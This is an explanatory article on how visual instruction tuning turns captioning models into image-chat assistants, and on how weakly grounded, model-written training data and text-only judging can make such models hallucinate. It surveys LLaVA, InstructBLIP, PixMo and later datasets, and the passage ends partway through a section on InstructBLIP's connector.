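# How instruction tuning turns vision-language models into assistants, and how weakly grounded training data makes them hallucinate

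## Background: from captioning models to models that take instructions

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text as output. Given a photograph of a yellow taxi and the question "What colour is the taxi?", it should answer "yellow". Early researchers built a separate system for each task, such as writing captions or answering short questions, as Vo (2026) recounts in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*. Today's assistants accept a photograph and almost any request about it. Much of the difference comes from visual instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions about images, each paired with the answer the developers want. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and used it to build a model called LLaVA. The method makes a model respond like an assistant, but it can also make the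 model assert things that the image does not support, partly because of the training answers themselves.

### The three parts of the model

Most current designs join an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

The image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers). A common type cuts the picture into small square patches, say 16 by 16 pixels, makes one vector per patch, and then mixes information between patches so that each vector also reflects its surroundings. LLaVA uses an image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024), CLIP's developers took 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and adjusted the networks until each image's vector lay close to that of its own caption and far from those of other images' captions. This training favours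 information that helps tell captions apart, and presumably does little to make the encoder keep details that captions seldom mention. Later parts of the model have no access to the pixels, so they can't recover what the encoder drops.

The connector translates the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model accepts. In LLaVA it is a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ for the resulting sequence of vectors, each as long as the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model therefore receives the picture much as it would a run of extra words. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses something more elaborate, a small network of 188 million parameters called the Q-Former. It reads the encoder's output through 32 learned queries and passes on 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, less than a tenth of the numbers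 in a typical encoder's 257 vectors of 1,024. This bottleneck is deliberate, because it forces the Q-Former to keep the visual information most relevant to the accompanying text, but it is also another point where detail can be lost.

The language model then writes the answer. LLaVA uses Vicuna, an open chat model, while BLIP-2 has versions that use models from two other families, OPT and FlanT5. All of these models were trained on large amounts of text before they were given images, so they have learned strong associations between things that usually occur together. The answer that text and general experience make likely, without the image, is called the language prior. The prior is often right, so it is hard to notice when a model relies on it.

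### Instruction tuning began with text

Instruction tuning began with language models, as *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) describes. Older datasets paired an input with an output, such as an article and its summary, but didn't state the task, so a model trained on them had no indication of which task a new input called for. Researchers then wrote the instruction into each example, which let one model learn many tasks and combine them. For instance, a model trained only on summarising and translating could summarise a text in another language. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from human-written examples and human feedback. A cheaper method, Self-Instruct, starts from a few human examples and has a strong language model write the rest. Stanford's Alpaca was trained on 52,000 machine-written samples, and Vicuna on about 150,000 conversations between people and GPT models.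 The survey also cites a warning from Gudibande and colleagues that text-only models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but did poorly on factual accuracy.

### Two training stages

LLaVA's training follows the standard order, which starts with an alignment stage. In this stage, the developers turned each of 595,000 image-caption pairs into a short exchange. The instruction was a randomly chosen request for a brief description, and the answer was the original caption. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix $W$. The result is a captioning model, which is a vision-language model trained on image-caption pairs but not yet on instructions.

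The next stage is visual instruction tuning. For the chatbot version, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on 158,000 samples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about images. Training now updated both $W$ and the language model. The encoder stayed frozen, so any gains in this stage came from changes in how LLaVA used the same visual vectors.

This two-stage recipe is still in use. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses 558,000 pairs in the alignment stage and 665,000 samples in the tuning stage, and it remains a standard setup for experiments. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to every encoder it compares. Developers vary which parts of the model they train. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) examines several models that follow the same two-stage order. InternVL2-8B updates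 its encoder during instruction tuning, while a model built on Llama 3.1 keeps the language model's weights frozen throughout multimodal training. *V-GIFT* (2026) describes a newer recipe, OneVision-1.5, with an intermediate stage that trains the entire model on high-quality image-text pairs.

Researchers agree less on whether the alignment stage is necessary. When Liu and colleagues skipped it and trained LLaVA directly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 90.92% to 85.81%. But *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) trains the connector and language model together from the start, citing earlier evidence that a single stage is more efficient and works better. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the LFM2 models' data schedule made separate connector training unnecessary, but the developers kept it because it did no harm. Whether the alignment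 stage is needed probably depends on how much data the later training contains.

### What the training rewards

Both of LLaVA's stages use the same objective, which is the ordinary objective of a language model with an image added to the input:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The training answer consists of $L$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_L$, which are words or pieces of words, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training updates. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the answer, and training increases the product of these probabilities.

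Suppose the training answer is "a white cat", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "white" 0.02 and "cat" 0.6. The product is 0.006. If training raises "white" to 0.4, the product rises twentyfold, to 0.12. The model might get there by using the colour information in the image, or because the cats in the training answers are usually white. The formula gives the same score either way. The score covers only the answer and the end token, a special token that marks where the answer stops, so the model learns how long an answer should be as well as what goes into it.

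The objective rewards the model for reproducing the training answer. The image is part of the input, but the objective has no separate term for whether the answer matches it. If a training answer mentions a bowl that isn't in the photograph, giving "bowl" a higher probability improves the score just as it would if the bowl were there.

The objective still encourages the model to use the image wherever the answer is true and hard to guess. To measure how much, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, took LLaVA-1.5 after its alignment stage and compared its error on each token of the instruction data with the real image and with a blurred one. The real image lowered the error, a negative logarithm of probability, by 3.59 for "white", making the word about 36 times as probable, but by only 0.01 for "of". The standard loss gives every token in an answer equal weight, so much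 of what the model practises is writing fluent English that doesn't require the image.

### A man ironing on a taxi

The LLaVA paper illustrates the starting problem with a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow taxi in city traffic, borrowed from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Asked "What is unusual about this image?", BLIP-2 replied "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab". This is a caption that could have been the reply to any other question about the picture, and it leaves out the ironing. LLaVA identified the ironing as unusual and explained that people normally do it at home, on a stable surface. Liu and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 describes the image instead of following the instruction.

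One photograph chosen by the makers of a rival model is weak evidence of a sharp difference between captioning models and models that follow instructions. Li and colleagues present instruction following as one of BLIP-2's abilities and show selected examples of conversation and storytelling. LLaVA could also answer some questions after the alignment stage alone. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the LLaVA-1.5 paper, reports that such a model, when asked for the colour of the ironing man's shirt, answered "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When the prompt also requested a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." Vicuna had been instruction-tuned on text, and it evidently kept some of that ability when an encoder was attached. Captioning models tend to fall back on description, especially when a question calls for more than naming what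 is visible. In another example, from the *Multimodal Foundation Models* survey, BLIP-2 was asked to explain a meme in detail and repeated the words printed on it.

### Good form and false content

BLIP-2's reply to the ironing question lacks format compliance. Format compliance means giving the kind, length and form of answer the user asked for, whether or not the content is right. InstructBLIP, an instruction-tuned descendant of BLIP-2, had the opposite problem with the same photograph. When asked "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail", it answered only "yes", which is correct but explains nothing.

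When the user asked what was happening in the scene, LLaVA gave a long, well-organised reply, but it described the man as "holding a portable ladder" when he has an ironing board. This is a hallucination, a statement about the image that the image does not support. It may concern an object, an attribute or a relation. Lee and Hwang test the sentence "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" against different pictures. If the animal is a dog, "cat" is an object hallucination. If it is a black cat, "white" is an attribute hallucination, and if the bowl is across the room, "next to" is a relation hallucination. Captioning models hallucinate too. BLIP-2 described the man on the taxi as "sitting", but he is standing. Researchers count such errors with tests such as CHAIR, which checks captions for objects that are absent from the image, and POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions about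 whether objects are present.

A model's answer is grounded to the extent that it depends on what is in the image. One can test this by changing the image and checking whether the answer changes. Grounding and truth usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model that calls every fire engine red without using the image will usually be right. A model can also use the image and still misread it. The ladder could be such a misreading, since an ironing board's folding legs look a little like a ladder, or it could come from the language prior, and the reply alone isn't enough to tell which.

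A model can get better at following the expected format while hallucinating more, because training rewards the form and content of an answer together. Thousands of training answers have much the same form, with full sentences, an explanatory tone and a similar length, so a model can learn it regardless of what the images show. The content, however, has to come from each image. When the image information that reaches the language model does not support what the training answer states, the model can improve its score only by guessing, so it is trained to state plausible guesses in the style of an assistant.

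Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a caption with one claim is free of error 95% of the time and an answer with ten claims about 60% of the time. When prompted for one short sentence about the ironing photograph, LLaVA-1.5 mentions a man ironing on the back of a moving car. When prompted for detail, it adds a suitcase and a handbag and suggests, based on them, that the man might be travelling.

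None of this is inevitable. With training answers that were true, within reach of the encoder and impossible to guess, a model that got better at reproducing them would also have to get better at using the image. Training data are weakly grounded when they fall short of that, which can happen in three ways:

- The answer is false of the image.
- The answer names details that the model cannot perceive, so that, as Liu and colleagues suggest in the LLaVA-1.5 paper, a model can learn to hallucinate even from accurate descriptions.
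- The answer can be guessed from the text alone, as with the common-sense questions that Lee and Hwang point out in LLaVA-1.5's own training set.

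## How the instruction data are made

In early 2023 researchers had hundreds of millions of captioned images, but few instructions about images paired with good answers. Writing these by hand would have been slow, so some developers had a language model write the questions and answers, and others rephrased existing datasets as instructions. Today's datasets still use both methods, and how an answer was produced largely determines whether it is true, visible to the model in the image, and hard to guess without the image.

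### LLaVA: a writer that cannot see the image

Liu and colleagues generated LLaVA's tuning data with a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. Their photographs came from COCO, a public collection in which people had already captioned each image and drawn boxes around objects. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The developers represent the photograph as text. They list its captions and, for each box, an object label and four numbers, which give the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture's width and height.
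2. They add a prompt that describes the kind of questions and answers they want.
3. They include a few hand-written examples for GPT-4 to imitate.
4. GPT-4 writes the text as if it were looking at the photograph, and the developers pair that text with the real image for training.

This produced 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of what the paper calls complex reasoning. In early trials Liu and colleagues also used ChatGPT, but GPT-4 wrote consistently better data, for instance on spatial questions.

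"Visual Instruction Tuning" generated conversations with a prompt that described GPT-4 as an AI visual assistant seeing an image. GPT-4 had to write questions about the type, number, actions and positions of objects, and only questions with definite answers were allowed. Those answers could include confident statements that something was absent. A writer working from captions can't reliably make such statements, because an object that no caption mentions may still be in the photograph. For harder questions, the prompt called for examples or reasoning steps "to make the content more convincing and well-organized", which concerns the form of the answers.

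The hand-written examples were the only human annotation the project added, and they encourage both caution and free invention. One begins with captions about a red fire hydrant in deep snow. The last question is what the image suggests about the winter, and the sample answer has several paragraphs on delayed public transport, trouble getting to school and strain on power lines, none of which is in the captions. In another example, someone asks whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill skiing. The sample answer is that the photograph is not enough to tell, though cross-country is more likely.

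### A worked example: luggage and an SUV

The paper prints one example in full. Its five captions describe people with luggage around a black vehicle in an underground garage, packing for a trip. Its bounding boxes mark three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, the largest of which is evidently the black vehicle, an SUV. The table compares statements from GPT-4's three outputs with these captions and boxes.

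| Output | Statement | Basis in the captions and boxes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The vehicle is a black SUV | "Black vehicle" in one caption, SUV in two, "van" in another | Supported, with some disagreement |
| Conversation | The people are trying to fit their luggage in, likely for a trip | Two captions | Supported |
| Description | Three people stand at the left, middle and right of the vehicle | Three boxes, centred at 0.47, 0.66 and 0.73 of the picture's width; the SUV runs from 0.26 to 0.79 | Number supported, positions only rough |
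| Description | There are two backpacks and two suitcases | Four boxes, but one backpack box and one suitcase box almost coincide | Possibly one object counted twice |
| Description | One backpack is near the left rear wheel | No wheel, and nothing about which way the SUV faces | Guess |
| Description | One suitcase is near the centre of the parking area | A box close to the picture's left edge | Unsupported |
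| Description | One of the other cars is behind the SUV and slightly to the left | All three other cars lie at or beyond the SUV's right edge | Contradicted |
| Reasoning | The luggage must not block the driver's view or make passengers uncomfortable | Nothing | General knowledge |

The conversation is mostly accurate because its answers stay close to the captions. Most of the errors are in the detailed description, where GPT-4 had to describe the whole scene from lists of coordinates. The reasoning answer contains nothing obviously false, but much of it would apply to any picture of people packing a car, so a model could learn to produce it without using the image.

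Some of the objects are also very small. The most distant car fills about 0.14% of the picture. If an encoder divides the image into 256 patches, a common number at the time, the car covers about a third of one patch. One example can't show how common these faults are, but it does show that the pipeline had no step for comparing the answers with the photograph.

### InstructBLIP: existing datasets in new wording

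*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses 26 public datasets in 11 groups of tasks, such as captioning, answering questions that need outside knowledge, and reading text in images. It trains on 13 and keeps the other 13 for testing.

InstructBLIP uses 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task. A COCO caption might follow "A short image caption:" in one sample and a request to describe the photo briefly in another. Templates can also reverse a task, giving the model the answer and asking for the question. For datasets with short answers, some templates include words such as "short" or "briefly", so that the model learns to associate brevity with those words instead of giving short answers to every request. This only partly worked, since InstructBLIP answered "yes" when asked to explain the ironing photograph in detail.

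The datasets differ greatly in size. If training drew on all of them equally, the model would see the small ones too often and overfit them, and it would learn too little from the large ones. Dai and colleagues therefore chose samples in proportion to the square root of each dataset's size. With $D$ datasets of sizes $S_1, \dots, S_D$, the probability that the next sample comes from dataset $d$ is

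$$p_d = \frac{\sqrt{S_d}}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} \sqrt{S_i}}$$

Suppose the mixture consisted of only two of their datasets, OCR-VQA with 800,000 training questions and OKVQA with 9,000. If sampling were proportional to the square roots of these sizes, about 894 and 95, OKVQA would supply 9.6% of the samples, compared with 1.1% if sampling were proportional to size and 50% if the datasets had equal shares. Each OKVQA question would come up about 9 times as often as each OCR-VQA question, compared with 89 times as often under equal shares. Dai and colleagues then adjusted some weights by hand, raising OKVQA, which has open-ended answers, and lowering a related dataset with multiple-choice questions.

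### MiniGPT-4: a captioning model's own descriptions

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a much smaller dataset in *MiniGPT-4*. After training on captions, their model repeated itself and broke off mid-sentence. They had it describe 5,000 images in as much detail as possible, and prompted it to continue whenever a description was 80 tokens or shorter. ChatGPT then corrected the language without seeing the images. About 3,500 descriptions passed a manual check, and fine-tuning on them took about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

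Zhu and colleagues say they checked that each description was correct, but the corrections they report concern stock apologies and redundant wording, so it is hard to tell how many false details they caught. The instruction to continue may also have introduced false details, since it made the model write more than it otherwise would have.

### Truth, length and variety

InstructBLIP's data are the most likely of the three to be accurate, because people who could see the images wrote many of the answers. But one of its 13 training sets contains 14 million web images, some with machine-written captions, and another is LLaVA's data, including any errors GPT-4 made. For images that contain writing, Dai and colleagues also used a separate text-recognition system to extract the text and added it to the instruction, so the model could sometimes copy the answer from there instead of reading it from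 the image.

Answers in LLaVA's data are much longer than those in VQAv2, one of InstructBLIP's question-answering sets. They average about 79 tokens, compared with 2.5 in VQAv2, calculated from token counts in *FineVision*, a later collection by Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025). Longer answers give the model practice in explaining things, which two-token answers do not, but they also contain many more claims that could be wrong.

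LLaVA's questions are worded in many different ways, but all its photographs come from COCO. InstructBLIP's data cover more kinds of images and tasks but use a fixed set of phrasings. MiniGPT-4's data contain only one task, and Dai and colleagues suggest that MiniGPT-4 may have done worse in one of their comparisons because it was trained only on long captions.

### Fuller descriptions and human checks

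This section covers open datasets because developers of the strongest commercial models do not publish their tuning data. One direct improvement on LLaVA's method is to give the text-only model that writes the data more information about each image. *MLLM-DataEngine* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) supplied GPT-4 with descriptions of individual image regions, their coordinates and any text found by optical character recognition. With this input, GPT-4 has to infer less, but it still can't check its answers against the image.

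In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) returned to human annotators to caption images for PixMo, a group of datasets from the Allen Institute for AI. Annotators who type captions tend to mention only a few prominent things, and they can paste in a commercial model's output, so the researchers had theirs describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. Software transcribed the recordings and a language model tidied the text. The resulting captions cover 712,000 images and average 196 words, compared with 11 for a COCO caption.

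PixMo's descriptions come from people who looked at the images. This removes the main cause of false statements in LLaVA's data, which was written by a language model that had no access to the images themselves. However, a person who studies a photograph for a minute and a half will notice things that the trained model's image encoder drops, so a careful human description may contain more details that the model cannot detect than a short caption does. Molmo, the model trained on PixMo, reduces this problem by encoding enlarged sections of the image as well as the whole.

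PixMo's question-and-answer sets vary in how closely anyone checked them:

- For 162,000 pairs, an annotator wrote a question about an image, and a text-only language model answered it from a machine-written caption and extracted text. The annotator, who could see the image, rejected answers and requested revisions until one was satisfactory.
- For another 214,000 pairs, a language model wrote both question and answer from the human caption alone. This is LLaVA's method with a much better caption, and it can still produce guesses and questions that don't require the image.
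- For 2.3 million pairs about charts, tables and documents, a language model wrote the code that draws the image, and then wrote questions from the code. The code specifies everything in the picture, so the answers need no guessing about its contents.

Deitke and colleagues also collected examples in which the requested object is absent, an absence that LLaVA's writer could not confirm. They put a tag such as "vqa2:" before questions from older datasets to keep the terse style of those datasets out of ordinary conversation. The model learns to give short answers only when the tag is present, much as InstructBLIP's templates use the word "short" to prompt brief answers.

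*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor project, relies more on model-written data. For its video captions, the project again recorded people's spoken descriptions, then added details from captions that Molmo wrote for individual frames. The final captions average 924 words and include statements from a model that can hallucinate. People wrote the questions and approved the answers for 212,000 question-answer pairs about videos and sets of images. A language model wrote another 1.3 million video pairs from a different model's captions, sometimes with a transcript of the soundtrack. These pairs had no such human check, so an error in a caption can pass into a training answer.

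### Answers written by models that see the image

Once models such as GPT-4V could accept images, developers could have them write answers directly from the images. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bee* with Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. They collected about 24 million image-text pairs from existing datasets, removed duplicates, and had the model discard instructions that did not fit their image, such as a request to solve a function problem paired with a picture of oranges. For most of the remaining pairs, the model used the image to replace a short answer with step-by-step reasoning.

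A verification step then compared the conclusion of each new answer with the original answer. The two had to match for factual questions, but only had to be consistent in theme and meaning for open-ended ones. Stronger commercial models retried the samples that failed, using longer reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues discarded those that failed again. The resulting dataset, Honey-Data-15M, contains 12.1 million shorter and 2.9 million longer chains of reasoning.

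The check works well when the original answer is right, but when the original is wrong, it rejects correct new answers and accepts incorrect ones that agree with the original. This matters because the final dataset includes about 471,000 samples from a source labelled LLaVA-Instruct-300k and 237,000 from the PixMo set that a language model wrote from captions. The check also compares only the conclusions, so a false remark about the image can survive in the reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL both wrote and verified answers, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

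### Large mixtures

Most open models now train on mixtures of many datasets, and old answers remain in them. LLaVA's 158,000 samples make up just under a quarter of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, which *DICS* (2026) still uses to test data selection. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) combined existing datasets into 22 million samples, balanced across seven categories, and *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reuses that collection unchanged. *FineViT* (2026) pools about 80 million samples from sources that include FineVision, Honey-Data and the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 collection. These sources overlap, so the same original answer may appear in the pool more than once.

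Mixing improves variety but doesn't correct individual answers, so some projects rework the data they collect. *Youtu-VL* (2026) reports that many open datasets were limited to yes-or-no or single-word answers, and refines them. Dai and colleagues faced the same problem with answer length in 2023. Other projects generate new labels. In its first tuning stage, *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) uses 42.2 million machine-labelled samples for locating objects and 18.4 million from public datasets. By the third stage, the public samples slightly outnumber the machine-labelled ones, at 8.4 million to 7.2 million.

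Wiedmann and colleagues built FineVision by converting more than 200 sources into 24 million samples. Claude helped write the conversion scripts, and people reviewed each script and a sample of its output. The reviewers checked that the new conversations matched the source annotations, but nobody tested whether the answers were true. A faithful conversion kept any error in the source annotations, and the collection includes 157,710 samples of LLaVA's data.

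They also had models score every question and answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The models rated formatting and relevance from the text alone, and more than 85% of answers scored 4 or 5 for relevance. They also rated whether the question seemed to require the image, judging from the question, and how well the image suited the question. None of the four prompts included both the image and the answer, so a fluent, relevant but false description could receive top marks on all four criteria.

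Wiedmann and colleagues found that removing low-scoring samples generally did not improve their models, and they concluded that these particular scores make poor filters. Their 11 benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether better filtering would reduce false statements in long descriptions.

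## The evidence that tuning produces assistant behaviour

LLaVA and InstructBLIP both started as captioning models, so researchers can compare each model's answers to the same questions before and after tuning. Scoring the answers is hard because a question such as "What is unusual about this image?" has many acceptable answers. Liu and colleagues had a language model grade LLaVA's replies. Dai and colleagues tested InstructBLIP on existing datasets with known answers, which are easier to score but less like ordinary conversation.

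### How LLaVA-Bench scores an answer

For their main test, Liu and colleagues took 30 COCO photographs and had their data pipeline write three questions about each: one conversational, one asking for a detailed description and one calling for reasoning. They scored the 90 answers as follows:

1. LLaVA answers the question from the image.
2. A text-only GPT-4 answers the same question from the photograph's true captions and object boxes. This is the reference answer.
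3. A text-only GPT-4 acts as judge. It receives the question, the captions and boxes, and both answers, and gives each answer one overall rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.
4. The final score expresses LLaVA's rating as a percentage of the reference's. If LLaVA gets 6 and the reference 8, the score is 75.

Liu and colleagues treat GPT-4's reference answers as an approximate upper limit because GPT-4 works from correct descriptions. A score of 100 would mean that the judge rated LLaVA's answers as highly as GPT-4's, but LLaVA's answers could still contain false statements.

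### LLaVA before and after tuning

Liu and colleagues then ran an ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of a method to see how much each contributes. They varied the tuning data and kept the test the same.

| Tuning data | Conversation | Detailed description | Complex reasoning | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (captioning model) | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Conversation only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
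| Conversation, 5% of the descriptions, 10% of the reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| All three types | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

The rise from 21.5 to 73.8 is far too large to be due to chance in 90 questions, but its cause is less clear. Tuning changed the data and also unfroze the language model. Liu and colleagues report no run in which they trained the language model for equally long on more captions, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the extra training.

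Surprisingly, a model trained without any conversations scored 81.5 on conversational questions, higher than the 76.5 scored by a model trained only on conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest that better reasoning also helps with conversation. The same scores could also arise if descriptions and reasoning examples taught the model to give longer answers and the judge gave higher scores for the added detail.

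LLaVA scored closest to the reference on reasoning questions (96.5) and furthest from it on detailed descriptions (75.3). Reasoning answers often rely on general knowledge, like the advice about packing the SUV in LLaVA's training data, while descriptions depend much more on what is in the photograph.

The test also closely resembles the training. The same pipeline generated both sets of questions, both use COCO photographs, and GPT-4 wrote the training answers and the reference answers and gave the ratings. A model that has learned to write like GPT-4 may have an advantage whether or not its statements are right.

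### The in-the-wild test

A second version of the benchmark differs more from the training data. It has 60 questions about 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches, and each image has a detailed description written by hand. LLaVA scored 67.3 on this version, BLIP-2 scored 38.1, and OpenFlamingo, an open model without visual instruction tuning, scored 19.1.

The gap between LLaVA and BLIP-2 depends heavily on the type of question. On conversational questions, LLaVA scored 57.3 and BLIP-2 scored 54.6, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On descriptions the scores were 52.5 and 29.1, and on reasoning they were 81.7 and 32.9. So nearly all of LLaVA's lead comes from questions that call for a long answer, which fits BLIP-2's caption-like reply about the man ironing on a taxi.

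This comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the three models also differ in their components and earlier training. It uses only 60 questions, and *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023), which tests larger versions of LLaVA on the same set, notes that score differences might not be statistically significant. The 2.7-point lead in conversation might therefore be due to chance, but the 49-point lead in reasoning is much less likely to be.

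### What a text-only judge can miss

One of the 60 questions is whether a fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. The photograph shows yogurt and a box of strawberries, and LLaVA wrongly answered yes. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", detecting the strawberries and the yogurt but not how they are related.

LLaVA may have said yes to strawberry yogurt because it tends to answer "yes" whatever is in the fridge. *LVLM-eHub* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation of eight models, found that LLaVA answered "yes" to every question in POPE, the test of whether named objects are present.

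The judge received only a written description, not the image. The description lists a plain yogurt, a blueberry yogurt and a third cup of unknown flavour, so it doesn't support the answer "yes" but doesn't rule it out either. The COCO version provides even less information, just a few short captions and some bounding boxes. If LLaVA mentions a blue handbag that appears in neither, the judge can't check whether the bag exists. It can catch answers that contradict the text, but may miss hallucinations that add to it.

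The single rating makes this worse. As an invented example, suppose the judge averaged its scores on the four criteria. A correct one-line answer might get 10 for accuracy, 8 for relevance, 4 for helpfulness and 2 for detail, which averages 6. A full paragraph with an invented object might get 6, 8, 8 and 9, which averages 7.75, so the less accurate answer scores higher. Liu and colleagues don't publish a separate accuracy rating, so readers can't tell how much of a gain came from better grounding.

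Later work shows that judges do behave this way, even when they have the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pairs of answers that people had already ranked, with instructions that listed much the same criteria as LLaVA's judge uses. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points lower when people had preferred the less informative answer than when they had preferred the more informative one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was about 41 points. Length explains only part of this, since equalising the lengths of the answers still left gaps of about 45 and 34 points.

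In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question is what a park is called, and the image doesn't show the name. The model acting as judge preferred an answer that invented a name over one that said the name wasn't visible. When they asked the same model directly, it correctly replied that the image didn't show the name. The model could evidently perceive what it needed, but didn't use it when judging. On one of the two benchmarks, removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 66.5% to 65.5%.

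Unlike LLaVA's judge, however, these judges had no written description of the image. *VisTW* (2025), a benchmark of questions in Traditional Chinese, is closer to LLaVA's arrangement because its judges received the correct answer. Averaged over several judges, the scores correlated with human ratings about equally well with the image (0.8463) and without it (0.8466), although single judges generally did better with it. A judge can therefore do without the image if its reference text covers everything that might appear in the answer. That is feasible for short factual answers, but five captions are unlikely to cover everything that might appear in a paragraph about a busy street.

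LLaVA's ablation is thus good evidence that tuning made the model's replies fuller and more responsive to the question, but not that a larger share of what the model said was true.

### InstructBLIP on datasets it had not trained on

Dai and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using datasets with known answers. They held out 13 datasets for testing. Some of these involved tasks that were new to InstructBLIP, because the researchers had kept four whole categories out of training: visual reasoning, questions about video, image-based dialogue and image classification.

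With FlanT5-XL as the language model, InstructBLIP beat BLIP-2 by an average of 15.0% in relative terms across 13 datasets. The median relative gain was 10%, on GQA, a set of reasoning questions about photographs, where the score rose from 44.0 to 48.4. Four datasets improved much more, by 28% to 54%, and three of those contain questions about videos, each of which InstructBLIP receives as four still frames. The largest gain was on MSRVTT-QA, where accuracy was still only 25.0%, up from 16.2%.

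Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with four language models, and the score rose in 51 of the 52 before-and-after pairs. The exception was on VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning), a set of true-or-false statements about the relative positions of objects. The version with FlanT5-XXL, the larger FlanT5 model, fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. One small drop could be noise, and the version with FlanT5-XL rose from 60.5% to 64.8%. But the two Vicuna versions reached only 54.3% and 52.1% after tuning, little better than guessing. Answers about spatial relations depend most directly on the image, and tuning did not reliably improve them on this test.

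The possible explanations for the gains depend on how Dai and colleagues scored the answers. For ScienceQA and several other datasets, they restricted the model to a list of possible answers and took the one it gave the highest probability. BLIP-2 could not lose marks there by replying with a caption, so something else must explain the rise on ScienceQA from 54.9% to 70.4%. Better use of the image might, but *MMEvalPro* (2024) tested popular benchmarks, including ScienceQA's image questions, and found that many questions don't require the image. On datasets with open answers, such as GQA, a correct reply in the wrong form may count as an error, so some of the gain could come from fixing the form.

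### Instructions compared with multitask training

InstructBLIP's tuning gave it practice on 13 datasets, and practice alone might have produced the gains. To check, Dai and colleagues trained BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL on the same datasets without instructions, an approach known as multitask training. They tried two versions:

- In the plain version, the model received each dataset's original input and output, with nothing to state the task. At test time it did receive instructions, except for captioning, where it scored better with the image alone.
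- In the tagged version, a label such as "[Visual question answering:VQAv2]" came before each input. Dai and colleagues tested this model both with instructions and with labels. For held-out datasets the label gave only the task, since the model had never met the dataset's name.

All the trained models did about equally well on the datasets they had trained on. On average across eight held-out datasets, instruction tuning clearly improved performance, while multitask training left it at about the level of untuned BLIP-2.

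This comparison is the most informative in either paper because the images and answers were the same in every run and only the wording of the input changed. It also includes a model that got just as much extra training without the instructions, which LLaVA's ablation lacks. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the plain model was first given instructions in the test, and the unfamiliar input may have hurt its performance. The tagged version reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the result supports the claim that training on many visual tasks doesn't carry over to new tasks by itself, and that it carries over better when the training inputs include instructions.

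An earlier experiment on a different model, OFA, supports the same conclusion. In *MultiInstruct*, Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) trained one version of OFA on a large collection of visual tasks with written instructions, and another with only the name of each task. They then tested both on nine new tasks, with five wordings of the instruction for each. The version trained on instructions did better on all nine tasks when scored on its best wording, and on seven when scores were averaged over the wordings.

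The difference was by far the largest on Grounded VQA, where the answer has to be a region of the image. The version trained on task names scored 0, and the version trained on instructions averaged 47.2. The original OFA also scored about 0, because it never produced the special tokens that stand for regions. So much of this gain comes from learning to give the kind of answer the instruction asks for.

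Training OFA with five instruction wordings per task instead of one also raised its combined score from 42.8 to 47.8. Its sensitivity to wording (the standard deviation of its scores across wordings divided by their mean) fell by more than half.

### A connector that reads the instruction

InstructBLIP differs from BLIP-2 in both design and training. BLIP-2's Q-Former does not receive the instruction, so the language model gets the same 32 vectors whether the user asks about the colour of a taxi or the number of pedestrians.

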